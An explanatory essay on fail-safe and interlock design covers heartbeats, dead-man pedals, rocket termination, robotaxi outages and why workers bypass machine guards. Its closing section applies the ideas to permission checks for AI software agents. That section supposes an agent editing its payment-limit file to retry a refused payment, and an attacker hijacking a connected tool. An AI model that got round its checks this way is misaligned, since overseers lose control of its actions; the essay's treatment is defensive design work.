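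A rough calculation shows how much a separate control can reduce the risk of an unintended firing. Suppose each of three relays has a 10⁻³ chance of sticking closed, and the computer that controls them has a 10⁻⁴ chance of wrongly closing all three. The relays alone would fail together with a probability of 10⁻⁹, so nearly all the risk comes from the computer, and a fourth relay under the same computer would not reduce it. If a hand-operated switch controls one of the three relays instead, and a person closes that switch wrongly with a probability of 10⁻³, the computer's error causes a firing only if that relay has stuck or the person has made a mistake. The total risk falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, some 500 times lower. Most of that gain disappears if the person relies on the same computer's display to decide when to close the switch.

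## Stopping a machine remotely and when power loss is unsafe

A robot arm behind a fence can have a wired stop button, but a driverless cart in a freight yard needs a radio link, which can drop out without warning. If the cart stopped only when it received a "stop" message, the operator couldn't stop it while the link was down. Designers therefore make the cart stop unless it keeps receiving regular messages.

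### Silence as a command to stop

The remote station sends a short "continue" message, called a *heartbeat*, several times a second. Each message restarts a timer on the vehicle, and if the timer runs out, the vehicle brakes. A flat battery in the handset, a jammed radio channel and a crashed program at the station all have the same effect as pressing the stop button. Software permissions that expire unless somebody renews them work the same way.

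The vehicle keeps moving while the timer runs. Suppose it travels at 2 metres per second, has a timeout of 300 milliseconds, and then brakes evenly to a halt over half a second. If the link fails just after a message arrives, the vehicle covers:

Before braking: 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m

During braking, at an average of half the speed: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 m

People therefore have to stay at least 1.1 metres away from its front. At twice the speed and the same braking rate, the vehicle travels 1.2 metres before it starts braking and another 2 metres while braking.

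A shorter timeout reduces the first distance but causes more spurious trips. Suppose the station sends a message every 100 milliseconds and 1% of messages are lost, independently. A 300-millisecond timer runs out when three messages in a row are lost. With 36,000 messages an hour, that happens about 36,000 × 0.01³ = 0.036 times an hour.

| Timeout | Distance to standstill | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
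| 100 ms | 0.7 m | About 360 an hour |
| 200 ms | 0.9 m | About 3.6 an hour |
| 300 ms | 1.1 m | About one in 28 hours |
| 400 ms | 1.3 m | About one in 2,800 hours |

The longer timeouts look better here than they would in a real yard, because radio losses tend to come in bursts. A lorry that blocks the signal for half a second blocks five messages in a row, which stops the vehicle under any of these settings.

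A heartbeat can also fail dangerously. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which sets rules for destroying errant rockets and aircraft at US test ranges, lists hardware faults that safety software must handle, including an input buffer that stops refreshing, so that the processor keeps reading the same data. A vehicle with this fault could keep reading the last "continue" message long after the station stopped transmitting. Numbering the messages lets the vehicle detect the repetition. The standard also requires that testers be able to introduce failures into fail-safe circuits and check the response, which for a heartbeat means cutting the link.

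Even a fresh, correctly numbered message shows only that the sender works. If a background program sends "continue" automatically, the vehicle will keep going after the operator has fainted or left.

### The pedal at Waterfall

A *dead-man control* relies on a person to supply the heartbeat signal. A train's brakes stay off only while the driver holds a pedal or handle, so a driver who collapses will probably let go, which stops the train.

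On 31 January 2003 a passenger train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, and kept accelerating. Less than 90 seconds later it entered a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h and overturned, killing the driver and six of the 47 passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated, possibly because of a heart condition. According to an archive record at Research Data Australia, a separate Special Commission of Inquiry found in its interim report that he had collapsed with the pedal still set.

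The driver had to keep the pedal in a middle position, and too much or too little pressure would apply the emergency brakes. He could use a twist grip on the power handle instead. Holding either one kept the brakes off, so the train would stop by itself only if he released both. A pedal stuck in its middle position was enough to prevent this automatic stop.

The driver weighed about 118 kg. Investigators measured the pedals on several trains and found that setting one took 84 to 96 newtons of force, but holding it there took only 39 to 54. No specification set a minimum for the holding force. In a simulator, police volunteers of the driver's height and weight pretended to be unconscious. The tests showed that the legs of anyone over 110 kg could hold the pedal down by weight alone if both feet were well forward. Tests in a moving train confirmed the simulator's results.

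The railway had known of the weakness for 14 years. In November 1988 an instructor wrote to the project manager that the weight of his own legs would hold the pedal in place. The manufacturer could not reproduce this at first but conceded in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kg. The investigation found no evidence that anybody improved the pedal's safety function afterwards. Some drivers also wedged the pedal in place with a flagstick. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 cars they sampled, though maintenance staff may have made some of them.

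Routine tests could not reveal the problem. In the 90-day inspection, an engineer pressed the pedal until an indicator lit up. This showed that a foot could set the pedal, but did not test whether a limp leg would release it. The pedal passed its functional tests even after the crash. It had worked as built, but it measured force on a plate, which an unconscious driver can also apply.

A *vigilance control* gives better evidence that the driver is alert. If the driver does nothing for a set time, it shows a light, then sounds an alarm, then applies the brakes. The train at Waterfall had no vigilance control. The driver's last probable action came about 68 seconds before the train passed the final signal near the curve, and a study for the Special Commission concluded that the type fitted to another fleet would have prevented the accident. But many of these systems take a minute or more to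 complete the sequence. At 117 km/h a train covers 1,950 metres in a minute, about the distance from the station to the crash. The investigators therefore did not regard vigilance control as a full substitute for a dead-man control, which should react as soon as the driver lets go.

The railway's other safeguard was the guard, who rode in the rear cab with his own emergency brake valve. He neither used it nor tried to contact the driver. He told the inquiry that he realised the train was out of control only when it did not brake at the usual place, by which time it was too late. Nobody had trained him to recognise a runaway train, and high speeds were common on that stretch. In the week up to the accident, 77 of 209 trains had average speeds there that were possible only by exceeding the speed limits. The guard was also probably tired, and he knew the driver as a cautious man.

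The guard had a separate brake, but his decision whether to use it rested partly on his trust in the driver, so he was not a fully independent second channel. Some guards were reluctant to challenge drivers at all. An alarm triggered by the train's speed would not have depended on a guard's trust in the driver or willingness to challenge him.

### Destroying a rocket in flight

A rocket that leaves its planned path may have to be stopped within seconds. A *flight termination system* shuts down its engines, or tears open its tanks with explosives, before it can reach people. In the traditional design, a safety officer on the ground sends a radio command to receivers on the rocket. Newer rockets carry onboard units that compare tracking data with preset limits and terminate the flight automatically if the rocket exceeds them. The space journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan quotes a NASA official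 who says a person typically takes three to five seconds to decide, while an autonomous system takes milliseconds. A rocket moving at one kilometre per second would travel three to five kilometres while the officer decided.

Explosive termination needs energy at the moment of use, so the de-energisation principle does not help, and a rocket with a dead termination battery keeps flying. The Range Commanders Council therefore requires a system in which no single fault can prevent termination. This usually means duplicating the system as two complete legs, each with its own power source, cables and connectors. The legs are mounted as far apart as possible, ideally at different angles, so that one shock does not disable both. They may share passive parts such as antennas. Where Range Safety, the range's safety authority, approves a single explosive charge, two separate sources must be able to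 set it off, one at each end.

The termination system must also work when the rocket's other systems have failed. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix D to Part 417* (2008), an earlier US rule for commercial launches, required the receivers to accept a destruct command only after a valid arm command. It also required crews to arm the termination system before arming the engines' ignition circuits, so a rocket could not launch with its stop function switched off.

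The range standard demands a reliability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 successful firings in a row, so the ranges accept evidence from the design, component tests and checks of the whole system before flight. The requirement for commercial launches depends on the danger. In draft guidance from May 2025, FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), the US aviation regulator ties it to the average number of casualties expected if a given failure occurs:

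- **Above 0.01**, the rocket needs a highly reliable system.
- **Between 0.001 and 0.01**, a reliability of 0.900 with 95% confidence can be enough.
- **At 0.001 or below**, the rules do not require a system.

The FAA counts a needless termination as a failure of reliability too. Rocket Lab's first flight had one.

On 25 May 2017, four minutes after Rocket Lab's Electron rocket took off from New Zealand, ground equipment lost contact with it and a safety officer ended the flight, although the rocket was on course for orbit. Rocket Lab blamed a "data loss time out" caused by a contractor's misconfigured telemetry equipment, SpaceNews reported. The company's chief executive, Peter Beck, called the mistake "an incorrect tick box". According to SpaceTech Asia, the contractor had not switched on forward error correction, which adds redundant data to a signal so that the receiver can repair damaged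 parts.

The officer was right to stop the flight, because nobody on the ground could tell a healthy rocket with a broken data link from a rocket in trouble. The weak point was a shared piece of ground equipment that the decision depended on. With any timeout, needless stops also rise disproportionately as the link gets worse. In the yard example, raising the share of lost messages from 1% to 10% increases needless stops from one in 28 hours to about 32 an hour.

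Starship's first flight, on 20 April 2023, had the opposite problem. The rocket went off course over the Gulf of Mexico, and its onboard system issued a destruct command. SpaceX said all the detonators fired as expected, but O'Callaghan reports that the rocket tumbled in one piece for about 40 seconds before it broke up. FAA (2023) called this an "unexpected delay" in a letter that closed the investigation. The letter cites 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the termination system.

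Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the system took far too long to rupture the tanks and needed a much longer detonating cord. If so, the sensors, computers and detonators all worked, and duplicating them would not have helped, because the fault was that the explosive did too little damage to a rocket of that size. A response-time limit might not have caught this fault either. Most US ranges accept up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the termination action, and charges can fire within that time without rupturing the tanks.

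Both flights ended without injuries because the rockets were away from people. In February 1996, a Chinese Long March rocket veered off course just after lift-off and crashed near a village. China reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds. The rocket had a termination system, but a retired US Air Force officer told O'Callaghan that China chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the pad.

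### Aircraft and legged robots

An aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state by switching off. Test ranges therefore clear people from the ground below and count a crash there as the safe state. If a remotely piloted aircraft has no autopilot, the range standard requires that it be unable to glide after losing its control link, so that it comes down inside the evacuated area.

Aircraft with an autopilot can stay stable for a while without a link. For these aircraft, the standard accepts the ordinary control link as a backup to an independent termination link if the backup cannot override the termination link. Designers may let the automatic fail-safe act only when both links are lost. This prevents many needless crashes, but the fail-safe will not act if either receiver wrongly reports a healthy link. The standard warns designers to look for such faults. Over a city, a deliberate crash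 is not an acceptable response, so the aircraft needs enough working equipment to reach a landing site.

A legged robot has a similar problem at a smaller scale, because most designs stay upright only while their motors make constant corrections. Cutting the power makes the robot fall, perhaps onto the person who pressed the button. If a 70 kg robot's centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, the same as the robot's kinetic energy at 4 metres per second.

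The robot could instead freeze and keep balancing, but that is a category 2 stop, which the emergency stop standard rules out because the motors stay powered. Its remaining option is to kneel or sit under power and then switch off. However, a timer that cuts the torque after a fixed delay would drop a robot that had not finished kneeling.

Standards for industrial robots developed around arms bolted to the floor. In 2025 ISO took up a separate project, ISO 25785-1, on safety requirements for industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay upright. Its drafters must decide what such a robot should do when someone presses the emergency stop button and when its power fails, and the two cases may need different responses.

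### Driverless cars that stop in traffic

A car can stand still without power, but where it stops matters. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire blacked out more than a third of San Francisco. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that over 130,000 customers lost power and that driverless taxis stood motionless at junctions. Their operator, Waymo, which had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, suspended its service.

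The cars' rule was to treat a junction with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car could also send staff a request to confirm it was safe to proceed, and Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that these requests came faster than Waymo could answer them.

This permission function relies on people, and it had enough capacity for separate problems but not for one that affected every car. Suppose 800 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes a minute to answer. About 13 people can keep up. If a blackout makes every car send six requests an hour, the work takes 80 people, and with 20 on duty the backlog grows by 3,600 requests an hour. Waymo eventually had its cars pull over and park, and announced an update to make them cross dark junctions "more decisively".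 The update should leave fewer cars stranded, but the software will make more of these decisions without a human check.

Three months later, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026). *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that some cars halted in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and that some passengers were afraid to get out. Nobody was hurt. Police blamed a "system malfunction" without saying what it was.

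So many cars stopped in one evening that the cause was almost certainly something they shared, such as a server, a network or a software version. A second computer in each car would not remove that dependence.

Waiting in place can also fail. Clark (2026) reports in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* that Waymo cars stuck in gridlock on 4 July 2026 had battery failures. A stationary car still draws power for its sensors and computers, and once the battery is flat it can't move out of the way.

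### What a controlled stop needs

To pull over after a fault, a car must still be able to steer, brake, detect the road and compute a path, using a power supply that the fault has not affected. Each of these functions therefore needs a backup. A two-channel robot cell needs much less because either channel only has to cut the current.

Disagreement between redundant computers is also harder to resolve in a car than in a robot cell, which can simply stop. If one steering computer commands a left turn and the other a right turn, the system must select one command. That requires either a third computer to outvote the faulty one or self-checks good enough to identify it.

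The backup has to work for only a short time. Suppose it fails on average once in 10,000 hours and the car needs ten seconds to reach the roadside. The chance that a working backup fails during those ten seconds is about 3 in 10 million, far lower than the chance that it had already failed unnoticed. If the car tests the backup every 1,000 hours, the chance of an unnoticed failure averages 10⁻⁴ × 1,000 / 2, or 5%. Testing it every ten hours, roughly once a day for a busy taxi, lowers that to 0.05%. Testing the backup often therefore matters much more than making it able to run for hours.

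Designers can also provide several ways to stop, in order of preference. A car that loses only its link to the operator could drive on to a parking place. If its main computer fails, the backup could steer it to the roadside. If the backup fails too, brakes that engage when power is lost can still stop the car in its lane. This last method is the simplest and most dependable, but on a fast road it leaves passengers sitting in a traffic lane, as the Wuhan taxis did.

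## How interlocks are bypassed or removed

The calculations so far assume that the interlock is connected. A dead-man pedal wedged with a flagstick, as at Waterfall, gives no protection however reliable its parts are. If an interlock spends a fraction b of its time bypassed, its average probability of failure on demand (PFD) becomes:

PFD = b + (1 − b) × PFD when connected

An interlock that fails on 0.1% of demands when connected, but is out of use 10% of the time, has an average probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 10.1%. The real figure is probably higher, because people tend to bypass a guard just when they need to reach past it.

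Interlocks are bypassed or removed in four main ways. Users defeat them to get on with their work. Maintenance staff disable them for a repair and forget to restore them. Designers leave them out of a new model because something else seems to do the same job. And companies that combine two systems may switch off an interlock in one because it interferes with the other.

### Guards that slow the work

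The best figures on how often users bypass safeguards come from Germany, where accident insurers collected 940 questionnaires in 2004, mainly about metalworking. About 65% came from inspectors and workplace safety specialists. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports that respondents estimated, from opinion rather than counts, that 14% of safeguards were permanently defeated and 23% temporarily. According to DGUV, safety specialists who worked inside the companies gave a lower total of just under a third.

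When asked why people defeat safeguards, respondents mostly mentioned time. Faster work, pressure to perform and higher output made up 43% of the answers.

Inspectors also filled in detailed questionnaires on 202 defeated safeguards that they had found or that staff had shown them. Since 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later, old machinery did not explain the problem. Defeating the safeguard took 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of the cases needed no specially made or purchased tool. About 30 to 40% of the machines with guards defeated for automatic running or for setting up had no safe way to do the job with the guard working.

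Saving time can be a strong incentive to bypass an interlock. Suppose a machine jams ten times a shift, and opening the interlocked door, waiting for the machine to stop and restarting it adds three minutes each time. If a bypass takes 12 minutes to set up, operators recover that time by the fourth jam and then save half an hour every shift. Needless trips also waste time, which fits Ye's observation that operators bypass functions that trip too often.

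The danger of bypassing a guard is hard for a worker to notice. If each jam cleared with the guard bypassed carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of injury, a worker who clears 2,200 jams a year has about a 2.2% chance of injury each year. Most would work for decades without an injury, but a company with 50 such machines should expect about one a year. This may be why operators in the German study rated the hazard at 2.5 on a six-point scale, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. Accidents had happened on 27 of the machines in the study and near accidents on 13, though defeated safeguards did not necessarily cause them all.

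The insurers' research institute ran a newer survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports their estimate that 27.2% of machines had defeated safeguards, 10% permanently and 17.2% temporarily. In wood and metal processing, the estimate was 39.6%. Most respondents believed the practice had declined over the previous decade. The two surveys cannot confirm this, because the older figures are for safeguards and the newer ones are for machines, which often have several safeguards. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news report on the survey, puts the resulting injuries at about 10,000 a year.

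Half of the respondents to the newer survey said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated bypassing, it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and respondents were twice as likely to report an accident. Tolerance may not cause the whole difference, since companies with badly designed machines have more reason to tolerate bypasses.

### Bypasses left in place after a repair

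In the older study, when people had defeated a safeguard for a particular task, 69% of the time they left it defeated when the machine returned to automatic running, though most could have restored it quickly. The next shift may not know about a bypass that someone else made, and 5% of the operators did not know that their machine had a defeated safeguard.

In 19 of the 202 cases, the manufacturer's technicians had shown the customer how to defeat the safeguard, and in ten the manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a code or a key. In the newer survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen manufacturers' employees defeat safeguards, most often while installing or testing a machine.

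Forgotten bypasses can leave an interlock out of use for longer than planned ones. If technicians bypass an interlock for eight hours once a year on a plant that runs continuously, it is out of use for 0.09% of the time. If they forget to restore it one time in a hundred, and nobody notices for six months on average, that adds 0.5%. A test after every repair would catch most forgotten bypasses, which is one reason the NRC required such tests after the breaker failures at Salem.

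### Replacing hardware interlocks with software

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine built by the Canadian company AECL. It could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or aim a much stronger beam at a target that turned it into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. In another position, it held a mirror for the light that staff used to align the patient. The strong beam was extremely dangerous without the target in its path.

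The Therac-6 and Therac-20, two models that preceded the Therac-25, could run without their computers and kept conventional hardware protection. Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains that their software only made the machines more convenient to operate. On the Therac-25, AECL removed many of the hardware interlocks and used software for the safety checks instead. Yet its first safety analysis left out the software, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*.

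*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the Therac-25 massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987, killing some and seriously injuring others. In December 1985, a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped pattern of reddened skin on her hip, and staff continued her treatment. The machine that treated her had already been modified after an earlier overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. According to Leveson and Turner, nobody acknowledged a malfunction in her case until later accidents were understood.

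The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine had two notable software faults. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and changed to electrons within about eight seconds, the machine could fire the strong beam with no target in place. The other fault could turn on the beam while the mirror was in position. The program added one to a small counter each time a check was needed, and it ran the check if the counter was not zero. Every 256th time, the counter rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check.

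The older Therac-20 had a fault related to the first of these. BTW Media reports that the fault could blow fuses or trip breakers, but that independent circuits kept the beam off. The fault was therefore a nuisance to hospitals using the Therac-20, whereas the Therac-25 injured patients.

The older machine's safe record was evidence that its software and hardware were safe together, but it was little evidence that the software was safe alone. Suppose a program commands a dangerous beam once in 100,000 treatments, and a hardware interlock fails to stop one in a thousand of those commands. Over a million treatments, the program makes about ten dangerous errors, and the chance that even one causes an accident is about 1%. If the manufacturer then removes the interlock, the same program causes about ten accidents in the next million treatments. Before removing an interlock that seems unnecessary,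 a designer therefore needs to know how often it has acted and why, including what blew each fuse.

In February 1987 AECL announced changes to the Therac-25, including a hardware circuit to detect an unsafe level of radiation and shut off the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner regard the circuit as an independent safeguard against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. It could catch undiscovered faults because it measured the radiation directly, regardless of the turntable position the software had recorded. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. A backup controlled by software may have the same fault it is meant to protect against.

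### Switching off a car's emergency braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. Volvo had equipped it with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

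The two companies had technical reasons for this. Both systems used radar on the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. The table combines the recorded events with Volvo's simulation of its own system. Both come from the US accident investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

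| Time before impact | What happened, or would have happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Uber's radar detects the woman and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The classification keeps changing; each change discards her earlier positions, so the software cannot predict her path |
| 2.5 seconds | *Simulation: Volvo's warning sounds* |
| 1.4 seconds | *Simulation: Volvo's system starts braking* |
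| 1.2 seconds | Uber's software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The car hit her at about 63 km/h. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movement. Its system avoided her in 17, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car had been travelling slightly faster than 69 km/h, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was meant to protect pedestrians. However, when a British research group reproduced the conditions on a test track with the same model of car, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

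Uber's software had its own emergency braking, but this did not replace everything Volvo's system could do. Uber's software delayed emergency braking for a second because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If it could no longer avoid a crash, it did not brake hard just to soften the impact. Uber relied on the operator to handle such cases.

Five months earlier, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. With Volvo's braking off and Uber's own restricted, Uber depended on one operator's attention, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It also concluded that disabling Volvo's systems had removed a layer of redundancy.

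After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency to stop the interference, so that Volvo's warning and braking could stay on. It also stopped holding back its own emergency braking and went back to using two operators. Removing a conflict like this takes engineering time, and two systems that can each apply the brakes will cause more needless stops than one. A company that has to switch one system off can limit the risk by first listing what it could do and checking that something else now does it.

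### Making an interlock harder to defeat

Under ISO 14119, ISO's standard for interlocks on guards, designers should consider any foreseeable defeat by hand or with readily available objects, such as coins, adhesive tape, wire and ordinary screwdrivers. A plain door switch with a roller is easy to tape down, but a *coded switch* responds only to a matching part on the door, called an actuator. The standard classifies the coding as low-level with up to nine variations, medium-level with 10 to 1,000, and high-level with more than 1,000.

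Coding does not help if a worker can unscrew the actuator from the door and leave it in the switch. Moving actuators like this was one of the most common methods in the 202 German cases. The designer therefore also has to fix the actuator permanently, for instance with rivets, and the plant has to control its spare actuators, which ISO counts as readily available objects. However, when an actuator breaks, the machine may stand idle until somebody finds a matching one.

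Designers can mount the switch behind a cover or out of reach. Defeating it then takes more time and tools, but so does inspecting or replacing it, and a forgotten bypass may be harder to see. The control system can also look for a defeated switch by checking whether the signals make sense. If workers must open a door to load each part, a machine that makes twenty parts without a signal that the door has opened probably has a defeated switch. The check has to match how people actually use the machine, or it will stop production needlessly.

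All these measures make a bypass harder but no less attractive. ISO 14119 also has a chapter on reducing the motivation to defeat an interlock. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012) traces much of the problem to machines that offer no safe way to set up, adjust or troubleshoot. In the newer German survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults among the tasks for which people most often defeat safeguards. A setup mode could let the worker watch the tool with the door open while the machine moves slowly, and only while the worker holds an enabling switch. The manufacturer has to design and test this mode and make it fast enough that people will use it.

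How often people defeat a safeguard also seems to depend on its type. About 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as interlocked doors, but only 15% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. But light barriers can't replace every door, because they can't stop flying metal or coolant.

### Allowing a bypass under conditions

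Some work requires bypassing an interlock even on a well-designed machine. In the newer survey, some respondents accepted this in exceptional cases if a risk assessment had set out other protective measures. Others asked for guidance on the exceptions permitted under TRBS 1112, a German technical rule.

A controlled bypass can be restricted to certain people and tasks, require substitute protection, and end automatically. When the time runs out, the interlock should return to service and stop the machine if its door is open. If the time limit is too short, it interrupts the repair, and workers may go back to defeating the interlock with tape and wire. In a chemical plant, restoring a shutdown function while its sensor is still disconnected could trip the whole process, so someone needs the authority to extend the bypass. Requiring a second person's approval helps only if that person examines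 the request, and the same is true of approvals for software agents.

A log of bypasses helps managers find the machines that need a better operating mode, but only if they read it. Uber had cameras facing its operators, yet supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. An alarm or flashing lamp alerts the next shift that a bypass is active, but if bypasses last for weeks, people will get used to the signal. Limiting the machine to low speed during a bypass may work better, because it gives everyone a reason to end the bypass once the repair is finished.

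### When an override can save a life

An interlock that nobody can override is most justified when the action it blocks is never useful. For example, no treatment required the Therac-25's strong beam without its target. Such an interlock could have delayed treatment if it tripped falsely, but an override would have had no legitimate purpose.

A door lock that keeps people out until a robot has stopped could also trap someone inside during a fire, so ISO 14119 covers escape and emergency releases for these locks. A release overrides the lock but leaves the stop function working, so opening the door still triggers a stop command.

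Cases in which the machine has to move are harder. A robot arm may have pinned a worker against a wall, or a driverless car may be blocking a fire engine while it waits for permission to proceed. Whether an override saves lives overall depends on how often people misuse it. Suppose an interlock blocks 1,000 actions, one of which would have saved a life. If people wrongly override 10% of the other 999, and 1% of those overrides kill someone, the override kills about as many people as it saves.

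People in German factories so often defeat guards to save time that a general override on every machine would probably do more harm than good. A narrower override could allow only slow movement, and only while somebody holds an enabling switch. Rescuers could then move a machine's arm off a trapped worker, but people would gain little by using the override for production.

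## Permission checks for software agents

A software agent consists of an AI model and an ordinary program, called the agent program, that runs the model, holds the passwords and keys, and carries out the actions the model requests. The model only produces text. To pay a bill, it outputs a request naming a payment tool, an account and an amount, and no money moves until the agent program reads the request and sends the payment instruction to the bank. The interlock therefore belongs between the request and the action, where separate software can refuse the request regardless of what the model outputs.

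Instructing the model never to pay more than £10,000 is no substitute for a permission check. The instruction makes a request for a larger payment less likely, but if the model makes one anyway, an agent program without that check will carry it out. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations not to rely on such instructions alone.

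### What the check has to satisfy

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that a malicious user might have legitimate access and run programs of their own. The assumption suits software agents, which also have legitimate access and can often write and run programs. Anderson's solution was a *reference monitor*, which compares every attempt to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. It has three requirements:

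- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that users can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson found that a Honeywell operating system of the time failed these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but lifted that limit while the operating system was doing work for the program, for instance reading or writing data. The operating system was therefore part of the check, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to verify. An agent program can have the same weakness if it has broader rights than the person who assigned the task and uses them on the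 model's behalf.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the principle of *separation of privilege*, under which a lock needs two keys that different people or programs can hold, as in the two-person rules for nuclear weapons. The paper also recommends fail-safe defaults, meaning that a system refuses every action unless a rule permits it.

### Paying an invoice

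Suppose a supplier sends a company an invoice for £4,800 and an agent requests payment. The request passes through five steps, and a mistake at any one of them can defeat the permission check.

Each agent needs its own identity so that the payment system can identify which agent made each request. If several agents share one administrator key, the log cannot show which of them made a payment, and anyone who steals the key can do whatever an administrator can.

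An agent's credential, such as a key or token, should authorise only what the task requires, such as payments of up to £10,000 from one account to registered suppliers, and should expire soon after the task ends. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain describes a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because every action carries the agent's identity.

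A separate program can hold the powerful credential so that the agent does not have to. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this arrangement for code uploads by Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent. When the agent runs on Anthropic's servers, it has only a limited credential. A program called a proxy checks each upload, including whether it goes to the permitted place, and only then attaches the real credential. A payment proxy could work the same way.

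The rule check is a short conventional program that compares the request with the purchase order, the supplier's registered bank account and the payment limit. If the agent can edit the file that holds the payment limit, it could raise the limit after a refused payment and try again. The check must therefore run where the agent has no write access. It must also run for every request, because the company may have removed a supplier since the agent started work.

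The company also requires a second approval, from a person, for payments above, say, £2,000. If that person sees only the agent's summary, "regular monthly invoice", the approval is not an independent check, because they can't see a wrong account number in the request. The approver needs to see the payee, account and amount from the request itself, next to the supplier's registered details. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a software version of this check, in which an automated reviewer for the programming agent Codex receives the exact action as well as a record of the conversation.

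**Execution.** The agent program should pay exactly what the person approved, and only once. If the agent can change the account number after approval, the approval is worthless. The program also needs a rule for what happens when the check crashes or does not answer. Suppose the check is unavailable 0.1% of the time and otherwise misses one bad payment in 10,000. If the program treats no answer as permission, the chance that a bad payment goes through is:

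0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

That is eleven times the risk of the check alone, and a better check would hardly reduce it. If the program refuses instead, 0.1% of payments have to wait, which matters little for an invoice.

### The audit tool that let a command through

On 4 October 2021 a faulty check helped take Facebook offline around the world. The company, now called Meta, was doing routine maintenance on the network that connects its data centres. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that a command meant to assess the network's available capacity had disconnected all the data centres. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but it failed because of a bug.

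Facebook also ran servers that translate web names into network addresses. If one of these servers cannot reach the data centres, it stops advertising itself to the internet. This is sensible when a single site has a fault, because the others can take over. This time every site lost contact at once and all the servers stopped advertising themselves, so nobody outside could find Facebook's services even though the servers still worked.

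Staff could not reach the data centres over the normal network or the separate emergency network, and many of their diagnostic tools had also stopped working. Facebook had to send engineers to the buildings, where strict security slowed them down. The company had regularly rehearsed losing a service, a data centre or a whole region, but never the entire network connecting its data centres.

Facebook did not explain why the emergency network failed. Communications of the ACM reports that a spokesman declined to add to the published account and that the exact command and bug are also unknown, so it is unclear whether the tool crashed or wrongly classified the command as safe. Facebook describes no other check that could have stopped the command. A separate program that limited any command to one region at a time could have contained the damage without needing to determine the command's purpose.

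### How often people approve

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests, and that within weeks they showed signs of approval fatigue, becoming less attentive as requests accumulated. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%. When the agent presented a whole plan, however, users rejected it 39% of the time.

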